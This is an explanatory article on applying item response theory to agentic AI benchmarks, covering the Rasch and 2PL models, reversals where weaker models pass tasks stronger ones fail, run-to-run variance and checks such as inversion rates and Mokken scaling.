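# When weaker AI models pass tasks that stronger ones fail: item response theory in agentic evaluations

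## What is item response theory, and what does it assume?

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that describe how test-takers answer test items. It assigns each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty, both on the same scale, and uses the gap between them to predict the chance of a correct answer. Psychologists and education researchers developed IRT for exams, and the international school surveys PISA and TIMSS use it to report their results. In the past decade, AI researchers have applied it to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare AI models. Here the test-takers are AI models, and the items are the individual questions or tasks in a benchmark.

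In its usual form IRT assumes that a more able test-taker has a better chance on every item. Results from AI benchmarks often seem to contradict this. Here is an invented example with three models and five tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | 4 |
| Model B | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
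| Model C | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | 1 |

Model A passes the most tasks but fails Task 3, which the weaker Model B passes. A result like this is a reversal. It might be due to chance, since Model A could pass Task 3 nine times in ten and have had one bad run. The grader might have rejected a correct solution. Task 3 might also require a skill that Model B has and Model A lacks, or the testers might have given Model A too little time or poor tools. We can't tell from the table alone which explanation is right.

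Real tables contain many reversals. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven AI models four attempts at each of 250 software-repair tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first, passing 67.1% of its attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came fourth with 64.2%. But GPT-6 Astra passed 17 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 failed on all four attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 33 that GPT-6 Astra never did.

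### How agentic evaluations work

In a simple benchmark, a model answers a question and a grader checks the answer. In an agentic evaluation, the model acts over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, and the grader checks the end result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent booking a flight. The agent may say at the end that it has booked the flight, but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

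A language model needs a scaffold to do any of this. The scaffold is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and control loop, so every score reflects the model and scaffold together. In its version of IRT, *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) therefore writes an agent's ability as the sum of two numbers, one for the model and one for the scaffold.

CWE-bench grades each attempt at a task as a single pass or fail. The researchers insert security flaws into a real open-source code repository. The agent receives the repository and a description of the threats the software faces, with no hint about what the flaws are, where they are or how many there are. It has an hour to fix them, without internet access. When it submits its work or runs out of time, a program attacks the repaired software with exploits written for the inserted flaws, then tests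 the software's normal functions. The agent passes only if the exploits fail and the normal functions still work.

Pass-or-fail results on agent tasks are expensive to collect. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that agent benchmarks usually have dozens or hundreds of tasks, while question-and-answer benchmarks have thousands. The eight agent benchmarks in that study have between 45 and 307. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on nine benchmarks under common conditions, cost about $40,000 to run, with only one run of each combination of model and scaffold. On its 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, the median run cost $163, and individual tasks cost from 8 cents to $32. Other benchmarks cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass over SWE-bench Multimodal at more than $2,200 for the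 most expensive of three frontier models.

Evaluators rarely repeat a task, so each cell of the results table is often based on one attempt. The tables also cover few agents. Ndzomga's eight benchmarks cover between 13 and 101 agents each, while exam data tend to cover thousands of test-takers. IRT can be fitted to tables this small, but the estimates have wide margins of error.

### The formulas

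The simplest version of IRT has one parameter per item. Statisticians call it the one-parameter logistic model (1PL), or the Rasch model after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P = σ(θ − b)

P is the chance of a pass, θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A model with θ = 1 has a 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, chance of passing a task with b = 0. Its chance is exactly 0.5 on a task with b = 1 and about 0.27 on a task with b = 2. A task's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing it.

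The 1PL's predictions depend only on the gap between θ and b, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty changes none of them. The zero point therefore has to be set by convention, and *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) sets the average difficulty to zero. One extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a pass (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) by e, about 2.7, on every task. An item's response curve is the S-shaped line that shows the chance of passing it at each level of ability. Under the 1PL, all items have the same curve, shifted left for easy items and right for hard ones, so no two curves cross.

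Real items differ in how well they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. The two-parameter model (2PL) adds a discrimination parameter, a, that sets how steep the curve is:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Suppose a strong model at θ = 1 and a weak one at θ = −1 attempt a task of difficulty 0. If a = 0.5, their chances of passing are 0.62 and 0.38. If a = 2, the chances are 0.88 and 0.12, so a single result is much stronger evidence of which model produced it. If a is negative, the curve slopes downward and the weak model is more likely to pass. With a = −1, the strong model has a 0.27 chance and the weak one 0.73. In *Decoding machine learning benchmarks*, Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2020) note that fitting can produce negative values, although they are not expected under the theory.

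Discrimination can vary widely between items in AI benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted both the 1PL and the 2PL to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models. Within every benchmark, the steepest items had roughly ten times the discrimination of the flattest, and statistical tests rejected the 1PL on all eight. Those benchmarks consist of single prompts and responses, so the result does not automatically carry over to agents, but it is a reason not to assume equal discrimination. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) fitted the 2PL to 29 models on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems, and found values of a from 0 to 5. The researchers had capped a at 5, so some of the true values may be higher, or there may have been too little data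 to estimate them precisely.

Multiple-choice tests need one more parameter, because a test-taker who knows nothing can still guess. The three-parameter model (3PL) puts a floor, c, under the curve:

P = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

With four answer options, c is about 0.25. This raises the chance that a model with θ = 1 correctly answers an item with b = 0 and a = 1 from 0.73 to 0.80. For a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty, the chance rises from 0.5 to 0.625. The floor set by c is seldom needed for agentic tasks. On CWE-bench, for example, an agent that does nothing is certain to fail, because the designers accept a task only if the unrepaired repository fails the checks.

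Software estimates θ, a and b by finding the values that make the observed table of results most probable. For each cell it takes P if the result is a pass and 1 − P if it is a fail, multiplies these together, and adjusts the parameters until the product is as large as possible. With few test-takers, the estimates can be unreliable. If every model above some level passes an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of a grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this problem by splitting their models into two halves and fitting each half separately. On AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the 25 items that looked steepest in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates back towards ordinary values, raised this to 68%. An agent benchmark with twenty or thirty test-takers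 has much less data than they had.

### The three assumptions

The formulas rest on three assumptions, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, set out in their review of the field.

The basic form of IRT assumes that a single number, the ability θ, captures everything about a test-taker that affects its results. Two models with the same θ therefore have the same chance of passing every item, so one cannot be better at cryptography while the other is better at web servers. Other versions of IRT give each test-taker several abilities. Whether reversals are a reason to use them is a separate question.

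**Results are independent once ability is known.** Across all models, passes on Task 1 and Task 2 are correlated because strong models tend to pass both. Among models of equal ability, though, item response theory assumes that a pass on Task 1 gives no further information about Task 2. Psychometricians call this local independence, and agentic tests could easily violate it. If a scaffold's editing tool crashes on large files, for example, the agent will fail every task that requires editing one, and the analysis will treat those failures as separate evidence about ability even though they share one software fault.

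Item response theory assumes that more ability never lowers the chance of passing any item. In the 2PL and 3PL models, this means the discrimination parameter, *a*, must be above zero. Chen and colleagues point out that if one test-taker has a higher estimated ability than another, the fitted model predicts that the first will do better on every item.

These assumptions are not equally essential. Sijtsma and Junker, in a historical introduction to IRT, list local independence and rising curves as the general assumptions of the modern theory and treat models with several abilities as one class within it. There is a good argument for keeping the assumption of rising curves in particular. *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales* (2024) illustrates it with a test of two items, one in mathematics and one in reading comprehension. There are four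 possible results: pass both, fail both, pass only the first, or pass only the second. If curves may rise and fall freely, they can be drawn so that each result has its own stretch of the θ scale. The model then fits perfectly, but θ is meaningless because a higher value no longer corresponds to being better at anything. The assumption is thus partly a definition, since it is what justifies calling θ an ability. This makes it more serious when a benchmark contains tasks that appear to violate it.

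### Strict order and probable order

A single reversal does not violate any of the three assumptions. It would violate an older, stricter model, the Guttman scale, named after the sociologist Louis Guttman. On a perfect Guttman scale, every test-taker passes all the items below a certain difficulty and fails all those above it. Chance plays no part, so a total score of three always means that the test-taker passed the three easiest items and no others. The 2PL approaches this pattern as *a* grows towards infinity and each response curve becomes a vertical step.

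The Guttman scale treats every reversal as an error. In the invented table above, changing Model A's failure on Task 3 to a pass would restore perfect order. So would changing Model B's pass to a failure, which would make Task 3 the hardest task, with no model passing it. We can therefore use the scale to detect an error, but not to tell whether the strong model failed by mistake or the weak one passed by luck.

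Rasch replaced Guttman's certain outcomes with probabilities. Under the 1PL, the Guttman pattern is still the most likely one for any given score, but other patterns are possible and some are quite common. If Model A has an ability of 1, Model B has an ability of 0 and Task 3 has a difficulty of 0, the chance that B passes while A fails is 0.5 × 0.27, or about 13%. If two models of similar ability showed no reversals on a benchmark of a few hundred tasks, that would be evidence against the 1PL. The important questions are therefore how many reversals there are, on which tasks, and whether they persist when the models try again.

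### What counts towards ability

Under the 1PL, when all models take the same items, a model's estimated ability depends only on how many it passes. Passing a hard item raises the estimate no more than passing an easy one.

The reason is visible in the algebra. Write y = 1 for a pass and y = 0 for a fail on each item, and let S be the number of passes. The logarithm of the probability of a model's results is

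θS − Σ y·b − Σ log(1 + e^(θ − b))

where both sums run over the items. The middle term does not contain θ, and the last term does not contain the results. The results therefore affect the estimate of θ only through S. The best estimate is the ability at which the expected number of passes, Σ σ(θ − b), equals the number the model actually achieved.

If a model passes two of three tasks with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, the equation gives θ ≈ 0.80 whichever two it passes. At that ability, the probability of passing only the two easier tasks is about 33%, while the probability of passing only the two harder ones is about 4%. Psychometricians have person-fit statistics to flag unlikely patterns like the second, but the ability estimate is the same for both. Passing the hardest task is evidence of higher ability, but under the 1PL the unexpected failure on the easiest task exactly offsets it.

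Item difficulty does affect ability estimates when models take different items. If two models each pass half of their tasks, the one with the harder tasks gets the higher ability estimate. This adjustment is the main practical advantage of IRT over plain scores, and it lets computerised exams give each candidate different questions.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the converse, a theorem from psychometrics that if the number of passes contains all the information about a test-taker's ability, the Rasch model must be the true one. Many AI leaderboards rank models by the share of tasks passed. Anyone who treats that share as a complete summary of ability is implicitly assuming a single ability and equal discrimination.

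The 2PL weights each pass by the task's discrimination, so the ability estimate depends on the weighted sum Σ a·y, where a is the discrimination and y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose three tasks have discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2. A model that passes only the third scores 2, while a model that passes only the other two scores 1.5. The first model gets the higher ability estimate although it passed fewer tasks. A harder task counts for more only if its discrimination is also higher.

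How much this changes rankings in practice depends on the benchmark. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) compared rankings by estimated ability with rankings by average accuracy and found that they differ more when discrimination is more uneven. On the Humanity's Last Exam questions, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.857, where 1 would mean identical, so most models ranked about the same under both. The differences matter for reversals because the choice between 1PL and 2PL can determine which of two close models counts as stronger.

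### From school exams to AI agents

IRT grew out of a weakness in older test theory, which measured people by their total scores. Frederic Lord, of the Educational Testing Service in the US, started from the problem that the peculiarities of a test's items can distort the distribution of its scores. In *A Theory of Test Scores and Their Relation to the Trait Measured* (1951), he worked out how scores relate to the underlying trait. Rasch developed his model independently and published it in 1960. In 1968, Lord and Melvin Novick published a general framework for the field, and Allan Birnbaum introduced the 2PL and 3PL in their logistic form. IRT became widely used only when cheap computers arrived in the late 1970s and 1980s.

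Machine learning researchers took up item response theory much later. *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, 2016) treated classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) as the test-takers and individual data points as the items. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016) brought the method to language processing. It estimated the item parameters from the answers of a large number of people, then placed language systems on the human scale, and found that high accuracy did not always mean a high IRT score. Later work mostly estimated the item parameters from the AI models' own results instead of human answers, so a model's ability score has meaning only relative to the other models in the table.

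In one of the most recent fits to agents, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues applied the Rasch model to CWE-bench. Every agent attempted every task four times, so they adapted the model to treat the number of passes on each task as binomial, like the number of heads in four tosses of a weighted coin. Because every agent made the same number of attempts at the same tasks, the total-score property applies, and the abilities come out in the same order as the pass rates. The fit adds a common scale for agents and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra form a top group with overlapping error intervals. Two more agents form a middle group, and the other five form a lower one. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of a pass is 77% for the top group, 61% for the middle group and 42% for the lower group.

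A 77% chance of passing the median task puts the top group about 1.2 units above it, and a 42% chance puts the lower group about 0.3 units below it. On a task one unit harder than the median, the formula gives the top group about a 55% chance and the lower group about 21%. Sixty-six of the 250 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) are higher on the scale than the strongest agent, so the fit gives it less than a 50% chance on each of them.

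The Rasch fit cannot account for some patterns in the same data. GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks and had mixed results on 44, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed all four on 132 and had mixed results on 66. The Rasch model predicts nearly equal numbers of mixed results for two agents of nearly equal ability, because it has no parameter for how consistent an agent is across attempts at the same task. The leading agent also changes from one class of security weakness to another. GPT-6 Astra passed 17 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 never did, but the fit gives both agents almost the same chance on each, so it can explain that difference only as luck.

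## How often do weaker models pass tasks that stronger ones fail?

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, measured how often reversals occur on 25 benchmarks. They ranked the models on each benchmark by overall success rate, compared every pair of models on every item, and calculated how often the stronger one did worse. They call the result the model inversion rate. They wanted to check that the data were orderly enough for the 1PL, and set 0.3 as the highest acceptable rate. All 25 benchmarks met it. These are the rates for the four agentic benchmarks and some of the others:

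| Benchmark | Content | Runs per item | Inversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | agentic: web browsing, files, reasoning | 1 | 0.251 |
| USACO | agentic: competitive programming | 1 | 0.205 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | agentic: reproducing published research | 1 | 0.192 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | agentic: software bugs | 1 | 0.112 |
| AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 | competition mathematics | 32 | 0.040 to 0.057 |
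| GPQA-Diamond | multiple-choice science | 4 | 0.249 |
| MedQA | multiple-choice medicine | 4 | 0.264 |

The rates on the agentic benchmarks are two to six times those on AIME, but the comparison is unfair. The AIME results come from twelve models ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and the smallest of these will rarely beat the largest at competition mathematics. The agentic results come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where most models are frontier models and much closer in ability. Each model also attempted each AIME problem 32 times, which averages out most of the luck, while the agents attempted each task once.

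High inversion rates also occur in tests that don't involve agents. GPQA-Diamond and MedQA used the same twelve models as AIME, yet their inversion rates are as high as GAIA's. Both are multiple-choice tests, so a weak model can pass an item by guessing, and averaging over four runs removes less luck than averaging over 32.

### How many reversals chance produces

Suppose a model with an ability of 1 and a model with an ability of 0 each attempt a task of difficulty 0.5 once. Under the 1PL, the stronger model has a 0.622 chance of passing and the weaker one a 0.378 chance. There are four possible results:

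| Result | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 0.622 × 0.378 | 23.5% |
| Both fail | 0.378 × 0.622 | 23.5% |
| Only the stronger passes | 0.622 × 0.622 | 38.7% |
| Only the weaker passes | 0.378 × 0.378 | 14.3% |

About one comparison in seven is a reversal, even though the task is sound and the 1PL holds exactly. The rate is lower on very easy or very hard tasks, because both models tend to get the same result. On a task of difficulty 4, it is under 2%. The rate rises as the models get closer in ability, up to a maximum of 25% when two equal models each have a 50% chance of passing.

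Research on model updates uses the term "negative flip" for an item that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024) compared old and new versions of several language models and likewise found more negative flips where the new version was only slightly better.

Studies divide the number of reversals by different totals, which greatly changes the rate. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on negative flips in image classifiers, divides by all items. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the items the old model got right. A third option is to divide by the items exactly one of the two models passes. For the pair of models above, on tasks of difficulty 0.5, these methods give 14%, 38% and 27%, respectively.

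Sun and colleagues' agentic rates must be of the third kind, the share of reversals among comparisons in which the two models got different results. Their figures for USACO show this. They report each benchmark's "item information", the average of 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that pass an item. When each model has one run, half of this number is roughly the share of comparisons in which exactly one model passes. USACO's item information is 0.472, so that share is about 24%. The stronger model in each pair is by definition the one that passes more tasks, so at most half of these comparisons, or about 12% of the total, can be reversals. The reported rate of 20.5% is well above this limit, so it cannot be a share of all comparisons.

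GAIA's 25.1% should therefore be compared with the 27% in the example, not the 14%. Chance could produce a rate like GAIA's if two models typically differed by about one unit of ability.

### The one-solver test

The 27% has a useful property, which is that it does not depend on the task's difficulty. Under the 1PL, a model's odds of passing are e^(θ − b). Now divide the chance that only the weaker model passes by the chance that only the stronger one does:

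P_weak(1 − P_strong) / P_strong(1 − P_weak) = e^(θ_weak − b) / e^(θ_strong − b) = e^(−gap)

The difficulty b cancels, so the weaker model's expected share of one-solver tasks (those that exactly one of the two models passes) is 1/(1 + e^gap). This share is 50% for equal models, 27% for a gap of 1, 12% for a gap of 2 and 5% for a gap of 3.

The same formula can be used to estimate the ability gap between models from the inversion rate. If every pair of models on a benchmark were equally far apart, the gap would be 1.1 units on GAIA, 1.4 on USACO and CORE-Bench Hard, and 2.1 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. In the CWE-bench fit by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, the top group of agents is about 0.8 units above the middle group and 1.5 above the lower one. The gaps for GAIA, USACO and CORE-Bench Hard are within that range, so chance alone could explain their overall inversion rates.

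This is only weak support for the 1PL, because some gap will fit any share up to 50%. Testing the 1PL properly requires dividing the tasks by kind. It allows only one ability gap between two models, so the weaker one should pass the same share of the one-solver tasks in cryptography as in web security, even if the cryptography tasks are much harder. Suppose each kind has 40 one-solver tasks, and the weaker model passes 4 in web security and 18 in cryptography. Its overall share is 27.5%, which looks normal, but shares of 10% and 45% are hard to reconcile with a single gap.

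A difference like this could arise from discrimination, without a second ability. Under the 2PL, discrimination multiplies the gap, so the weaker model's share is larger on tasks with flatter response curves. But as long as the curves rise with ability, its expected share cannot exceed 50% on any kind of task. A share clearly above 50% is therefore evidence against every single-ability response model with rising curves.

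Statisticians already use one-solver tasks to test whether two systems differ. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends McNemar's test for comparing agents. If one agent alone passes n₁ tasks and the other alone passes n₂, the test statistic is (|n₁ − n₂| − 1)²/(n₁ + n₂), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. On a 50-task benchmark of difficulty 0.5, the pair in the example would produce about 26 one-solver tasks, split 19 to 7. That gives a statistic of 4.65, just enough to show that one model is stronger. If those 26 tasks were divided evenly into two kinds, the weaker model's share of each kind would have a standard error of 12 percentage points. Only a very large difference between the two shares would be detectable, so most agentic benchmarks are too small for this comparison unless evaluators pool many pairs of models.

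Weaker models have also done better than stronger ones on some questions in larger question-and-answer benchmarks. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested old and new versions of two small models on the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. A question counted as changed only if the difference in accuracy was larger than variation between runs could plausibly explain. Llama 3.1 was better than Llama 3 overall, and in economics, law and psychology more questions improved than got worse. In physics, however, Llama 3 did better on 60% of the changed questions. Qwen 3's weaker predecessor likewise did better on 56% of the changed questions in law. The variation between subjects was statistically significant for both pairs, but the evidence for the Qwen pair is less secure because randomly swapping the version labels could produce as many worsened questions as Cacioli observed.

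Agents show a hint of the same pattern. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models five runs at each of 100 software tasks, with partial credit for incomplete solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by similar margins, 20.8 and 17.2 percentage points, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on 13 tasks and higher than GPT-6 Astra on 28. If the models differed only in a single ability, we would expect those two counts to be closer. However, the one-solver formula does not apply to partial credit, and GPT-6 Astra's slightly smaller lead explains some of the difference.

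### How much agents vary between runs

The chance calculation assumes that a model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, and agents often do. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models five times on each task of GAIA and of τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. They scored each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs passed. The score is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, 0.36 if it passes four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it passes three. Average consistency was low for every model. Stronger models were not reliably more consistent, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, so their runs differ more.

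The variation remains even when evaluators set the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its next word, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and found as much variation at zero as at the usual settings. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change an occasional word, which then affects everything that follows.

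In one example, the model Qwen3-32B tried twice, at temperature zero, to add a method to a class in Django, a Python web framework. The two runs began with the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and passed.

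Small differences like this can make many results unstable. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents passed 34.4% of its attempts. In five attempts at each task, it would be expected to pass 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results would be mixed on more than a third of the tasks. The overall score can still be steady. When *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times, the agent's score on a 100-point index had a standard deviation of only 0.94. Yet of 32 test scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

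Reversals can occur even between two runs of the same model. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two models 64 times on each GAIA question and separated the variation between questions from the variation between runs. On the hardest level, GPT-5 passed 44.2% of its attempts, and 37% of the variation in its results was between runs. From these figures, we estimate that after GPT-5 passes a question, it has about a 21% chance of failing it on the next attempt. For the older GPT-4o, which passed only 6.6% of attempts, the chance is about 65%. Some of these failures were probably timeouts, since the researchers counted any attempt longer than two minutes as a failure.

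When two models' scores vary this much between runs, a single run can put them in either order. On one office-software task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 and a Gemini model 0.10 on their first runs, but on their third runs Qwen scored 0.10 and Gemini 0.70.

### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs reduce the role of chance, but the first few do less than one might expect. The following table returns to the models with abilities of 1 and 0 and the task of difficulty 0.5, and gives the probability that each passes more of its runs:

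| Runs per model | Weaker passes more | Equal | Stronger passes more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 47% | 39% |
| 5 | 13% | 18% | 69% |
| 32 | 2% | 1% | 97% |

Running each task five times hardly changes the number of tasks on which the weaker model does better. It mostly turns ties into wins for the stronger model. With 32 runs, inversions almost disappear, which partly explains why AIME's inversion rates are low.

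Five runs per model show the size of a reversal better. In this example, the weaker model has only a 0.5% chance of passing at least four of five runs while the stronger passes at most one. For two equal models that each have a 50% chance of passing any run, the figure is 3.5%. A reversal this large is therefore good evidence against chance if the models are far apart in ability, but much weaker evidence if they are close.

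Mustahsan and colleagues show that evaluators with a limited budget can estimate an agent's average score most precisely by using as many different tasks as possible, with few runs of each. This suits a leaderboard but leaves each individual result uncertain. Evaluators can study reversals with fewer runs by rerunning only the tasks on which they occurred and counting only the new runs. Including the original runs would bias the answer, because the evaluator chose those tasks for their unusual results. For the example pair, a chance reversal on a task of difficulty 0.5 would recur in a new pair of runs only 14% of the time.

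### Which reversals need an explanation

Chance can explain a single-run reversal between two models of similar ability. The evaluator may also have misjudged which model is stronger, in which case there was no reversal. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true difference of two percentage points on SWE-bench Verified typically takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a difference of one point takes 36.

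Several runs can also mislead if the evaluator asks only whether a model ever passed. For example, GPT-6 Astra passed 17 CWE-bench tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. If two equal agents each have a 20% chance of passing a task on any attempt, the first has a 59% chance of passing at least once in four attempts, and the second has a 41% chance of never passing. Both will happen on 24% of such tasks, so chance could easily produce 17 cases in 250.

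On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the five-run average scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by at least 40 percentage points on 14 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scores higher on eight of these and GPT-6 Astra on six. Based on the typical variation in each model's scores between runs, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 7 points. Scores on some tasks vary more than that, but chance is unlikely to account for many of the 14 differences. Claude Opus 5.5's overall lead is not statistically significant, so we do not know which model is stronger, but the weaker one leads by at least 40 points on at least six tasks.

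Even an improbable result can be due to chance if researchers search enough comparisons. Ndzomga's data for GAIA cover 32 agents and 165 tasks, which gives 496 pairs of agents and 81,840 comparisons. If every agent ran each task five times and every comparison resembled the example, then in about 400 comparisons the weaker agent would pass at least four runs and the stronger at most one. Researchers who pick the most striking cases from a table that large should test them again on new runs. Reversals that cluster in one kind of task, as in Cacioli's physics questions, are also worth investigating, even if none is striking individually.

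One task on ExpertCrowd-SWE concerns how Asynq, a tool for running background jobs, should handle a cancelled job. Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%, even though Claude Opus 5.5 has the higher overall score, 67.3% to 32.5%. Some tasks in this benchmark have "gates", conditions that reduce the score to zero if violated, such as leaving the project's own tests unchanged. Gates zeroed only 11 of Claude Opus 5.5's 500 runs across the benchmark, so five zeros on one task are very unlikely to be bad luck. We could not learn from more runs whether the model keeps making the same mistake or the grader keeps rejecting valid work, because either would produce only zeros.

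## Can item response theory represent and detect such reversals?

If weaker models consistently pass a task and stronger ones consistently fail it, the task's response curve falls as ability rises. The 1PL model cannot represent this because it gives every item a rising curve with the same slope. The 2PL model can, if the item's discrimination parameter is negative, but several recent AI studies rule out negative values before fitting the model.

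These studies restrict discrimination to positive values in different ways. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) defines it as positive. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) estimates its logarithm, which can take any value while discrimination stays positive. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) also estimates the logarithm, for 24 models on ProofGrid, a benchmark of machine-checkable proofs. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a log-normal prior, which gives negative values a probability of zero.

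An invented item shows the effect. Its difficulty is 0 and its true discrimination is −1, and the other items have already fixed the models' abilities. The table gives the true chance of a pass at three levels of ability, followed by the closest fit of each IRT model:

| Ability | True chance | 1PL | 2PL, positive discrimination only | 2PL, any discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 73% |
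| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 50% | 27% |

The 1PL predicts that stronger AI models are more likely to pass the item, when they are actually less likely to. The constrained 2PL comes closest by flattening the curve, so it reports almost no discrimination for the item. A log-normal prior pulls the discrimination estimate up from zero, so the reported curve may even rise slightly. Researchers who shorten a benchmark by keeping its most informative items would drop this one without learning that strong AI models tend to fail it.

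Adding parameters for guesses and slips does not help. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues) uses a four-parameter model (4PL), which keeps the 3PL's floor for guesses and adds a ceiling for slips. With a ceiling of 0.9, even the strongest model fails an easy task one time in ten. That makes reversals more common, but the curve still rises towards its ceiling, so the stronger model is still more likely to pass each task.

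### Models and checks that allow a falling curve

The simplest remedy is to let discrimination take either sign. A normal prior stabilizes the estimates while still allowing negative values. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) uses normal priors this way to compare programs that detect AI-written text. However, reversing the sign of every ability, difficulty and discrimination leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a negative discrimination has meaning only relative to the other items. It means that the item's curve falls where most of the others rise.

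Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a clear case when they fitted their eight safety benchmarks together, using a normal prior and a single ability. HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, had an aggregate loading of 0.92 (a loading is the counterpart of discrimination in models that can have several abilities). OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that merely look harmful, had a loading of −0.64. Its items could all be sound and still produce a negative loading, because they reward the opposite habit. Fitting OR-Bench-Hard alone would not reveal this opposition, because the curves for all its items can rise together.

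Even an unconstrained 2PL curve cannot change direction. If weak models pass a task 20% of the time, middling ones 70% and strong ones 30%, the best-fitting 2PL curve rises from 35% to 45%, with a discrimination of about 0.2. The task then looks like an ordinary item that separates models poorly, even though strong models do much worse on it than middling ones.

To see a hump, an evaluator has to plot the pass rates directly instead of fitting the formula. The usual method is to rank the models by how many *other* items they pass, divide them into groups, and compare the groups' pass rates on the item in question. The ranking excludes that item because a pass on it would otherwise move a model into a higher group and make the curve seem to rise.

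Robert Mokken published a method of this kind in 1971. Mokken scaling keeps the three assumptions of IRT (one ability, local independence and rising curves) but does not require the curves to have a particular shape. If the assumptions hold, the pass rate on an item cannot fall as the score on the other items rises, except by chance. Mokken scaling also checks pairs of items for Guttman errors, in which a model passes the harder item and fails the easier one. If 60% of models pass one item and 30% pass another, and the results are unrelated, 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of models will make this error. The scalability coefficient H is 1 minus the observed error rate divided by this expected rate. An observed rate of 3% gives H = 0.75, and a rate above 12% makes H negative, which can happen only by chance if the three assumptions hold.

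The inversion rates that Sun and colleagues calculated are a related check that also needs no fitted curve. But each rate is an average over a whole benchmark, so it can hide a few bad items. If the stronger model did worse in 70% of comparisons on three tasks out of 50, and in 10% on the other 47, the benchmark's inversion rate would be 13.6%, less than half of the 30% limit that Sun and colleagues set. Finding those three tasks requires a separate rate for each item.

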